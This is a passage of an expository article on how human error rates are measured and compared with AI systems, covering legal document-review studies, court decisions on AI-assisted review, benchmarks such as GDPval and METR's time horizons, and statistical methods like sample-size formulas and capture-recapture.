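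The students' precision of 5.0% probably reflects the rarity of responsive documents rather than guessing. The published figures imply that only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were responsive to that request. If reviewers find 75.6% of these and wrongly select 4.4% of the others, they will select about 1,900 responsive documents and 36,000 nonresponsive ones, which gives a precision of 5%. The students would then have been right about nearly 96% of all documents.

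Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 responsive documents that the professionals had missed in the last two requests. They classed 65% as plain errors, such as an email in which someone says he will be shredding until 11 a.m. Another 31% were errors only under the Topic Authority's interpretation, which treated automatic warnings about a full mailbox as documents about destroying records. They considered the other 4% debatable. But they made these judgments themselves, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry.

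### Objections to the 2009 reference answers

The reference began as the manual reviewers' own answers, so they would have scored 100% if nobody had appealed. Only successful appeals could lower their score, so their measured accuracy depends on how diligently their competitors looked for mistakes. One of the seven requests drew so few appeals that the organisers considered its final answers unreliable, and Grossman and Cormack didn't use that request.

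It isn't obvious which side this procedure favours. Grossman and Cormack noticed that nobody had appealed a few of the manual reviewers' mistakes, which raised the reviewers' scores. But during their work the research teams could consult the Topic Authority, who later ruled on their appeals, while the manual reviewers had only the Topic Authority's written guidelines. Grossman and Cormack argue that manual review had the advantage because these guidelines were more detailed than what the teams received. A team also had no reason to appeal a mistake it had made too, so if the team and the manual reviewer both missed a responsive document, both got credit for rejecting it.

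The manual figures come from a sample with a higher proportion of responsive documents than the full collection. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers might have missed more of the responsive documents if they had read all 836,165. But the estimate assumes a single reading, and a law firm might add a second check.

Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams, out of eleven, that they considered most likely to beat manual review. They corrected the statistics for this choice, and the differences in precision remained highly significant. Their result shows that the best technology-assisted reviews of 2009 beat these manual reviewers, but not that an average product would have. The winning entries also weren't automatic. People at Waterloo read every document that their team submitted, though they read far fewer documents overall, about 14,400 per request.

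### The 2021 exchange over human review

In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), the lawyer Robert Keeling and his colleagues challenged the idea that software reviews documents better than attorneys. They reported an experiment in which having attorneys read the documents a program had selected raised precision from 80.69% to 96.4% and lowered recall by only 2.67 percentage points.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, replied that these numbers were wrong. They reconstructed the results from other statistics in the article:

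| | Expert says responsive | Expert says nonresponsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys kept | 1,236 | 148 | 1,384 |
| Attorneys rejected | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| Total selected by the program | 1,293 | 309 | 1,602 |

Precision after the attorneys' review is 1,236 ÷ 1,384, or 89.3%. The program's recall was 75%, so its 1,293 correct selections imply 1,724 responsive documents in all. Recall after the review is therefore 1,236 ÷ 1,724, or 71.7%, a loss of 3.3 points.

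The corrected table also gives a human error rate. The attorneys wrongly rejected 4.4% of the responsive documents they read and wrongly kept 48% of the nonresponsive ones. A program had already classified these documents as responsive, so the nonresponsive ones were probably harder to judge than average, and the 48% wouldn't apply to an ordinary collection of email.

Grossman and Cormack also objected to the comparison. The 2011 article studied exhaustive manual review, whereas Keeling and his colleagues compared software alone with software followed by human review. They used one collection and reported no confidence intervals. Even with the original numbers, the experiment would show that attorneys can improve a program's precision, which is much narrower than the claim that people outperform software.

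### What tests of generative AI use as the truth

Older technology-assisted review systems learned from labelled examples. Generative AI tools classify documents from written instructions, often the same protocol that a legal team gives its human reviewers. *Beyond the Bar* describes an early trial of this approach, with GPT-4 in a live case. Since people and the AI can work from nearly the same instructions, comparing them fairly should be easier than before, though the comparison still depends on the reference standard used to score both.

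The easiest reference to obtain is an earlier review. HaystackID's *Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025) reports a test on about 30,000 documents that the company's own reviewers had already classified. HaystackID acknowledged that human review is imperfect but treated the earlier classifications as correct. This has the same drawback as testing automatic medical coding against a hospital's billing codes.

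*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* partly avoided this problem. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in electronic evidence, tested a tool called aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a client's closed case. Two attorneys who had led the original review coded the documents again, with instructions not to defer to the earlier answers or the AI's. They split the documents between them, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed.

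The AI selected 554 documents, and 469 of them were among the 559 that the two attorneys considered responsive. Recall was 83.9% and precision was 84.7%. But the tool had also labelled 368 documents "borderline", and these figures count them as rejected. Counting them as selected raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%. (An earlier draft gave recall as 89%. The final version uses the same number of documents, so the change probably comes from the reference answers or the scoring.)

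The two attorneys had also helped adjust the AI's instructions. In two trial rounds of 50 documents each, they ruled on its disagreements with the original reviewers, and the researchers reworded the instructions accordingly. The final instructions may therefore reflect these two attorneys' idea of responsiveness, which would help the AI on a test they graded. A third experienced attorney might have given it a lower score.

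The article concludes that the AI found responsive documents about as well as attorney reviewers did, with fewer false positives. It doesn't report the attorneys' recall or precision on responsiveness, so readers can't check the comparison.

A second part of the study does allow a rough human baseline. The original reviewers and the AI had both tagged the documents by topic, and the two lead attorneys decided the cases where the tags differed. For three topics, the article gives enough counts to work out both sides' accuracy:

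| Topic tag | AI recall and precision | Original reviewers' recall and precision |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 100% and 18% | 88% and 56% |
| Issue 3 | 89% and 64% | 83% and 67% |
| Issue 8 | 82% and 100% | 95% and 57% |

On Issue 3, people and the AI were about equal. On Issue 8, people found more of the relevant documents but also tagged many documents wrongly. Issue 1 covered only documents from 2023, and the tool had no access to their dates. These estimates count every tag on which the AI and the reviewers agreed as correct, so they leave out shared mistakes. The article's percentages for Issues 3 and 8 don't match its counts, and for Issue 3, recall and precision seem to be swapped. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the AI's results are little evidence of how current systems perform.

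### A review that measured its own recall at 100%

A second Redgrave study, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum, Nelson and Reiss, 2026), directly compared people with the same AI tool. Keeling summarises it in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which makes the tool. The collection was about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing and controlled substances, so merely mentioning opioid sales wasn't enough.

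Cimplifi supplied a team of 24 people, who reviewed the collection with older technology-assisted software. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) says the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers and marked 73 as responsive.

| | AI workflow | Human team with older software |
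|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The sample contained 73 responsive documents, so the recall figures mean that the AI found about 64 of them and the team about 47. In *Gen AI TAR*, an analysis for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron says the gap is statistically significant. The AI also selected more nonresponsive documents, which somebody would have to read or hand over.

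The human team's own check of the documents it had set aside gave a recall of 100%, but the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. Cameron explains that the usual check didn't catch responsive documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The software also learned from these rejections and became more likely to set similar documents aside. An estimate of recall leaves out human error unless the sample includes the documents that people read and rejected, as well as those that the software rejected. The study attributes the 64% to this team and setup and doesn't extend it to older software in general.

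### Correction or persuasion

After the expert had finished, the researchers showed him 151 documents that he had marked nonresponsive and the AI had marked responsive. This time he could see the AI's reasoning and the passages it cited. He changed ten of them to responsive and six to borderline, and kept his original answer on the other 135.

Keeling interprets the ten changes as responsive documents that the expert had missed. On that reading, the sample contained 83 responsive documents. The expert had found 73 of them (88%) and the AI about 74 (89%), so the AI was about as complete as the expert whose answers had been treated as correct. The human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had selected.

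This interpretation is plausible. Someone who reads 1,000 documents can easily overlook a sentence in a long attachment. If the AI quotes that sentence and it plainly meets the legal test, the expert should change his answer. He also rejected the AI's argument about nine times out of ten, so he wasn't simply deferring to it.

But Cameron points out that the AI may have persuaded him without being right. Whether an email shows "reckless disregard" of a rule is often debatable, and a fluent argument with citations can make one side look stronger. The expert saw only the AI's case for calling the document responsive, and an opposing argument might have changed his mind back. No second expert judged the 16 documents without seeing the AI's reasoning, so the study can't show whether the AI corrected his mistakes or only persuaded him.

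Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts sometimes change their answers on a second look, as the fingerprint examiners did on about 10% of their decisions. Cormack and Grossman report in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* that Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. When he reviewed 2,798 of them again without seeing his first answers, he changed his answer on 901. The sample wasn't drawn evenly from the collection, so his inconsistency over all the emails could be much lower. The Redgrave expert changed 16 of 151 answers, or 11%. He didn't reread a comparison group of documents without the AI's reasoning, so we can't tell how many answers he would have changed anyway.

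The second look could also only add responsive documents, because the expert didn't reconsider the nine or so that he had called responsive and the AI had rejected, or the 64 that both had selected. If the AI's reasoning had changed his mind about some of those, the number of responsive documents would have fallen. Cameron calls the expert's 12% miss rate a minimum for this reason, but it is a minimum only if the ten changes were corrections. If the AI persuaded him, the changes don't show that he had missed anything.

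The headline recall of 88% uses the expert's original answers, so persuasion didn't affect it. Persuasion becomes a problem when evaluators replace those answers with the revised ones. If the expert reconsiders only the documents that the AI selected, the AI's precision can't fall. Here it rose from 29% to about 33%, and each change in the AI's favour also raises its recall. An AI that argues well for wrong answers would gain in the same way as one that finds real mistakes. A second adjudicator who never sees the AI's reasoning would remove that advantage.

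In Cormack and Grossman's study, Christman judged the emails without seeing any AI reasoning. He reviewed the 901 disputed emails a third time, and the researchers treated those judgments as final. By that standard, he could have achieved the same recall and better precision with technology-assisted review while reading far fewer emails. But Christman was the only judge, so any mistaken idea of relevance he held throughout would have remained in those final judgments.

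### Vendors' claims to surpass reviewers

The software company Everlaw makes the broadest claim, in Pasternak's *GenAI Document Review Surpasses Human Performance on Real World Litigation Data*. Everlaw tested its tool on 7,737 documents from four cases and reported a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.67, measured mostly against the first round of human review. It compared these scores with human results that ranged from 0.25 to 0.8 for recall and from 0.05 to 0.89 for precision.

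Everlaw's summary gives no source for that range, but the ends of the range match the lowest and highest manual results in Grossman and Cormack's table of Enron requests. If the range comes from that table, it was measured on other documents and requests, against a different kind of reference. It is also so wide that a tool with a recall of 0.3 and a precision of 0.1 would fall within it.

Only one of the four cases had a second round of human review, and in that case Everlaw compared the tool with the first-round reviewers. The tool's recall was 0.82 and the reviewers' was 0.6, which is the basis for the claim that the tool outperformed people by 36%. This provides a human baseline for one case, but the summary doesn't give the reviewers' precision. Reviewers can raise recall by selecting more documents, so recall alone doesn't show whether the tool or the reviewers were more accurate.

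Relativity has claimed that aiR for Review was "twice as accurate" as human reviewers. Checkers overturned 16.4% of the human reviewers' decisions in one case and 7.9% of the AI's in another, similar case. The checkers' decisions were treated as correct. The two cases may have differed in difficulty, and the checkers may have been stricter in one than in the other. If the checkers could see the AI's reasoning, it could also have persuaded them to overturn fewer decisions. The figures would then be consistent with the AI making half as many mistakes as the human reviewers, or just as many but with more convincing explanations.

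### When courts require accuracy figures

Research on human error has helped decide what American courts allow. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck was the first judge to approve technology-assisted review, partly because studies had found it more accurate than the alternatives. *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) added that courts shouldn't hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than manual review or keyword searches. To apply that rule strictly, courts would need to know how accurate manual review is, but the law requires only a reasonable search.

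Keeling, Mangum and colleagues write that a recall of 70% to 75% is widely considered acceptable for technology-assisted review. Like the 95% expected of medical coders, this range is a target, not a measurement of how well people do.

Early in 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted that no legal authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are responsive. On July 1, a federal court in California allowed this use in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn had used 25 keyword searches to narrow its documents and then let aiR for Review make the final decisions, while people checked samples. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls it the first federal decision to accept this use, though the plaintiffs hadn't challenged the AI itself.

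The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rates and the number of people who checked the AI's answers. Lawyers call such requests "discovery on discovery", and the standard the court applied requires a party to show a specific deficiency first. The court refused the requests because the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents.

The standard spares companies the expense of defending every review in detail. It also makes it harder for the plaintiffs to discover that documents are missing, because an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to do so. Without one, they need some other sign of a gap, such as an email that refers to an attachment they never received.

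Other courts have required more. Ahmadia and colleagues list a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that made the parties disclose recall and the share of documents that were responsive, but set no minimum for either. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the court described an elusion test as useful for checking a production. Courts in several other cases have given the parties a validation procedure to follow, which settles in advance what they will measure.

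## How AI benchmarks report or omit human performance

Some AI benchmarks test whole pieces of professional work, such as a legal memo or a financial model, instead of single questions. Measuring how well people do these tasks is expensive because one task can take a person several days. Benchmark developers have handled this in different ways, which affects what an AI system's score means.

### Blind comparison with one professional's work

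OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, spending over an hour per comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human deliverable. *GDPval* concludes that the best models of 2025 were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work.

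A win rate against one professional doesn't measure how often either side makes errors. A model could win half of its comparisons with accountants if every report were sound and graders chose on layout, or if every report contained a wrong total. The win rate also depends on which accountant wrote the human report. Reviewers checked each GDPval task about five times and experts revised it between reviews, so the human deliverables may well be better than ordinary work.

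The graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The average was 71%. If two graders always picked a winner by tossing a coin, they would get 50%. (A tie against a win counts as half agreement, so this isn't the plain percent agreement used for other tasks.)

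Grading mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so any gap in quality looks smaller than it is. If there are no ties and each grader independently picks the worse deliverable 18% of the time, two graders will agree on about 70% of comparisons. A model that is better on 30% of tasks will then appear to win 37% (0.30 × 0.82 + 0.70 × 0.18). The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

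The closest thing to an error rate in GDPval comes from a follow-up on comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5 lost. Other experts rated about 29% of its losing deliverables as unfit for use, including 3% that would be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. They most often chose "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they thought the model's deliverable was better. GPT-5 beat the human deliverable in 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and at most about 18% of its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. The researchers didn't collect the same ratings for human deliverables that lost to GPT-5, so the 18% can't be compared with a human rate.

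This gap also affects GDPval's estimate of how much time AI saves. In one scenario, a professional asks GPT-5 for a deliverable, spends 109 minutes reviewing it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task in 404 minutes. On average, this is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the time needed to review human work or the possibility that it is also inadequate. If human work needed the same 109-minute review, using GPT-5 would be 1.20 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that the professional redoes the task whenever GPT-5's deliverable doesn't win, although many of the losing deliverables were usable.

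*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) goes further and treats each win or tie against the human deliverable in GDPval as a successful task worth its full dollar value. An AI system can therefore succeed by matching a faulty human deliverable, or fail by producing a usable one that is slightly worse than the human's. The study also uses AI judges instead of experts. Three of them agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but this counts only exact matches, so it isn't comparable with the experts' 71% agreement.

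### Timed human attempts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has people attempt the same tasks as the models, but mainly uses how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the calculation uses about 230 tasks, each with a measured or estimated human time. A model typically attempts each task eight times and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

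According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the people METR timed were professional contractors with about five years' experience on average. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that METR uses only their successful attempts to calculate a task's length. Suppose three engineers try a task. One finishes in two hours, one in four, and one gives up after eight. The task's recorded length is about three hours, although a third of the engineers failed. A reader who learns that a model fails half of all three-hour tasks may assume that skilled people would complete all of them.

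ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then count as longer. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Leaving out human failures therefore matters more for a claim that a model can do a day's work than for a claim about how quickly models are improving. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers. Those tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had done them, which could change the measured rate of progress.

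*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes counting human failures by measuring the longest task length at which a model succeeds more often than the people tested. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period. METR has given human success rates little weight because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Those weak incentives are a serious problem for the new measure. If contractors quit because continuing wasn't worth the money, their failure rate reflects the pay more than their ability, and the measure would show models overtaking them too early. But dropping the failures treats people who tried hard and couldn't do the task as if they had never taken part.

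Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that collecting human baselines for 50 tasks lasting 32 hours each, with two people attempting each task, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the human times for METR's longest tasks are more often guesses than those for its shorter tasks. She cites this as one reason not to take literally the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Human data has therefore been weakest on the long tasks that matter most for the newest models.

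Some work needs a system that succeeds 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at that success rate would require many more tasks, all very short, and that reliable human baselines are harder to get for such tasks.

### Leaving out the human pass rate

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) deliberately give no human baseline for MBABench-2.0, the benchmark they present in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In each of its 101 tasks, an AI agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. To pass, the agent has to answer every question about the results correctly and break only a few of more than 100 rules, such as keeping fixed numbers out of formulas. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

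One of their reasons is that the pass mark reflects what the work requires, not how often a particular group of people meets it. This is a good argument for an absolute standard. A bank that needs a valuation with correct totals can't use a workbook with a wrong total, whoever built it. An agent that passes 16% of tasks would need close checking even if people passed only 10%.

They also argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that there is no standard choice for any of these. The disputes over speech transcription show how much these choices matter. But agents' results also depend on their working conditions. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate differed greatly between Codex and ChatGPT, and the researchers reported both. They could also report separate human pass rates for junior analysts working alone and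 for senior analysts whose work a colleague had checked. Their estimates of how long each task takes already assume a reference person with at least three years' experience who may still need to look things up.

The time needed to measure a human baseline is a stronger objection. Poeltl and colleagues say a reliable baseline would need several qualified modellers for each task, and they estimate the hardest task would take 33 hours. The benchmark took about 2,095 person-hours to develop. Testing people on every task could easily take longer than that, although testing them on a sample of tasks would take less time.

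The paper gives difficulty ratings and time estimates instead of a human pass rate. These indicate how much expertise and time a task needs, but not how often a person would get it right. For example, an estimate that a modeller needs nine hours for a task doesn't show whether the resulting workbook would pass.

Poeltl and colleagues also give evidence that the standard is attainable. Their experts' reference workbooks answer all the questions correctly. For every rule that the AI judge grades, the team also has a workbook that satisfies it, though they sometimes had to modify the workbook first. They didn't grade the reference workbooks on all the rules together, because the workbooks can lack the documentation and formatting required of agents. The best agents pass some tasks, so the standard can be met, but this doesn't show how often people meet it.

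Meeting any one rule is much easier than meeting nearly all of them at once. The pass mark allows one violation among the most important rules, and two, three and two at the three lower levels of importance. The table shows how often a modeller would stay within these limits if all 128 rules applied, violations were independent and the judge made no mistakes.

| Share of rules the modeller follows | Chance of staying within the limits |
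|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 90% | 2% |

These chances don't account for calculation mistakes, which would lower the pass rate further. A careful professional who follows 95% of the rules would fail most tasks, and one who follows 90% would almost never pass. Without human results, a reader can't tell whether 16% is far below what professionals achieve, about the same or better.

The paper still compares the agents with people. It attributes 28% of the agents' calculation failures to a lack of professional judgement, which it describes as not following practices that a human expert would apply by default. A human baseline would have shown how often experts apply them. The paper's example of a costly spreadsheet mistake involves a person. When Barclays bought assets from Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led a junior associate to include 179 assets the bank didn't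 intend to buy.

### Explaining why there is no baseline

The chemistry and biology reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows for cases where a human baseline isn't possible. If a report has none, the developer should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and provide and explain another point of comparison. MBABench-2.0 is outside the standard's field, but its developers do both, using task difficulty and estimated human time as the other comparison.

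In biology, a missing human score can affect a decision about safety. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about why laboratory experiments failed. That result is more alarming if specialists score 40% than if they score 90%, because the model may then give a novice better advice than an expert could. According to STREAM, some developers have reported scores "above human average" without clearly defining how expert those humans were, and others have left out highly relevant human comparisons.

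For tests with a human baseline, STREAM also asks developers to explain how they got people to perform at their best. This would expose weak incentives of the kind METR worried about. Publishing some details could help people misuse a model, so STREAM recommends giving sensitive material to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

STREAM sets requirements for reporting, not for the quality of the tests. A developer can follow it in full without publishing a human performance figure, as long as the report gives a reason. Readers can then at least judge the reason for the omission.

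### Counting machine errors but not human errors

Supporters of AI systems sometimes complain that evaluators count a machine's errors but ignore the errors people make in the same work. The benchmarks above give this complaint some support. The GDPval researchers rated the severity of GPT-5's failures but not of the professionals', and Poeltl and colleagues exempted their experts' workbooks from most of the rules for agents. METR's task lengths leave out people's failed attempts. These choices may make people look more reliable than they are. The complaint doesn't apply to GDPval's win rate, though, because professionals lose whenever graders prefer the model's work.

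People usually defend judging AI more strictly than people by arguing that one system can repeat a mistake for all its users. In MBABench-2.0, some agents used simple interest where the task called for the Canadian method of compounding. An analyst who made this mistake would affect only their own spreadsheets, but a widely used model could repeat it for every Canadian loan at many banks.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans, of which 100 are Canadian. If 100 analysts divide the loans among themselves and each gets 1% wrong for unrelated reasons, there will be about 100 errors, some too high and some too low. A model that gets every Canadian loan wrong and the rest right has the same 1% error rate, but all its errors affect the same group of customers and may be in the same direction. A second copy of the model would probably miss them when checking the work.

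Seven different agents made the same mistake on a question in MBABench-2.0 that asked how much cash came in from share capital. The answer was 26.4 million, but they gave the total balance of 933.6 million. Poeltl and colleagues class this as a misreading. They may be right, but without human attempts at the same question, it's hard to tell whether the wording would have misled people as well.

When an AI system repeats an error, its developer may be able to fix it for every user with one correction, whereas a manager has to correct analysts' habits one at a time. People also share mistakes when they learn from the same manual or copy the same template. The possibility of repeated errors is a good reason to examine which mistakes people and machines make, as well as how many. It can also justify a stricter error limit for a widely used system, but not the assumption that the people it would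 replace make no errors.

Comparing people and AI separately also leaves out how they perform together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the convention of calling a problem solved once an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. They want researchers to test people working with AI as well. In the double-standard dispute, this would mean counting the errors left in work that people do with AI and in work they do without it. Both totals would include human errors, and the first would also include a repeated machine error each time the person failed to catch it.

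Such tests are slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and Kulveit and colleagues would reserve the full version mainly for systems close to deployment. Testing the AI alone can't replace them, because a more accurate system doesn't always make the human-AI team more accurate. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which maximising an AI system's accuracy could make the team's results worse, because people had trouble predicting how a more complex system would behave.

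## Measuring a human error rate where none exists

Many AI tests have no human baseline, partly because collecting one is expensive. A cheaper option is to estimate how often people err from work they are already doing or from existing records. These estimates require stronger assumptions, most often that one person's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

### A new baseline on the same items

The most direct method, and the most expensive, is to measure a new human baseline. The number of items depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If people and the system answer separate sets of items, each set needs about n items:

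n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 items per set. At two minutes an item, that is about 77 hours of human work.

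| Error rates to tell apart | Items per set |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies in related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without justifying the number. People who err 2% of the time have a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 100 items. With 100 items per set, an evaluator could reliably distinguish a 5% error rate only from a rate of about 17% or higher.

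Having people and the system answer the same items reduces the number needed. Only items that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which is more accurate. Suppose people err on 2% of items and the system on 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the evaluator still needs about 2,300 items, but only one set, which halves the number of reference answers to prepare. Usually some items are hard for both. If half of the system's mistakes are on items that people also get wrong, about 1,600 items are enough.

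These numbers hold only if each answer is separate evidence about people in general, which isn't true if a few people answer everything. Suppose half of all coders err on 0.5% of records and half on 3.5%. If 23 randomly chosen coders each do 100 records, their 2,300 answers give about as much information as one answer each from 1,100 different coders. If five coders each do 460, their answers give less information than one answer each from 400 different coders.

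Which people are tested can matter more than how many. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human completion times were all off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the models' time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Many researchers recruit through a qualification test, which makes the group more accurate than the pool it came from. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 online workers took a test on marking errors in texts. The researchers invited those who scored above a threshold, and 45 took part, so the error rate of this group is that of roughly the best fifth of the applicants. Some people also pass a short test by luck and then do worse on the real task.

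A human error rate depends on how unfinished tasks are counted. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises METR for letting people drop tasks on which they were making no progress and for mostly stopping them after eight hours. If people get 70 tasks right and 10 wrong and abandon 20, their error rate is 12.5% if the abandoned tasks are excluded and 30% if they count as errors. A report should therefore give the number of tasks right, wrong and abandoned.

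Incentives need to reward the performance the evaluator wants to measure. An advertisement for METR contractors, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered one bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than the other participants. The speed bonus makes sense for measuring completion times, but in a study of error rates it would reward people for skipping a final check. A flat hourly fee also has a weakness, because workers earn the same for careless answers as for careful ones.

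Finally, the *Guidelines* recommend that two or three experts judge a first batch of answers together and write down their decision rules. The experts should judge later answers without knowing whether a person or the system gave them. If the evaluator excludes participants who fail attention checks, they should report this with the error rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to justify any human summary figure that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model, which would let readers see when the model is compared with only the best or worst participant.

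### Planted items with known answers

A cheaper method is to slip items with known answers into people's ordinary work and count how many they get wrong. Microsoft did something similar when it sent its test calls to a transcription vendor along with the usual recordings. This method measures people working at their normal speed and under normal pressure, but the answers accumulate slowly. If five coders each receive ten planted records a day, it takes 46 working days to collect 2,300 answers.

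The result applies to ordinary work only if workers treat planted items like any others. They may notice that a record has appeared before or looks unusually tidy. Suppose coders err on 4% of ordinary records, but recognise half of the planted ones and take enough care to err on only 1% of those. The measured error rate is then 2.5%. If a wrong answer on a planted item can cost workers their pay, they have good reason to look out for them and warn each other.

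The planted items may also be too easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested online workers with four questions drawn from items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. Such questions are a sensible check that workers understand a task but would be a poor measure of their error rate, because items that everyone agrees on tend to be easy.

An evaluator can also plant mistakes in finished work to measure what share of mistakes its checkers find. If a proofreader finds 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the proofreader probably finds about 80% of the real ones too. If the proofreader also finds 120 real mistakes, the text had about 150 of them. But if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones, the true number is higher.

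### Two independent checkers

Two people who check the same text separately can provide a similar estimate without planted mistakes. Suppose one checker finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The first checker found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the first checker also found 80% of all the errors, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so about four of an estimated 50 remain. If the text contains 10,000 words and each error affects one word, the original writer's error rate is about 0.5%. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. According to El Emam and Laitenberger, software engineers can use it to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

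The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose the text really contains 80 errors, half of them easy and half hard:

| | 40 easy errors | 40 hard errors | All 80 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker finds | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Second checker finds | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Both find, on average | 23.6 | 0.4 | 24 |

The counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50 errors, which would leave four unfound. But 34 remain. The first checker found most of the second's errors because both found mainly easy ones, and the calculation wrongly assumes the same success rate for the hard ones.

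Real inspections show the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low, so an estimate from two checkers is best treated as a likely minimum.

Other problems can make the estimate too high. If one checker concentrates on names and the other on dates, their lists will overlap little even if each is thorough. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because they usually appear on only one list. Someone should confirm each reported error before doing the calculation.

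Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer an interval to a single estimate. In the example, a 95% interval for the total runs from the 46 errors already found to about 55, so up to about nine might remain. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it wouldn't reveal the 34 remaining errors in the table.

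### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If three or more people answer the same items, a statistical model can estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Use the current estimate of each person's accuracy to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
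2. Use those probabilities to estimate each person's accuracy again.

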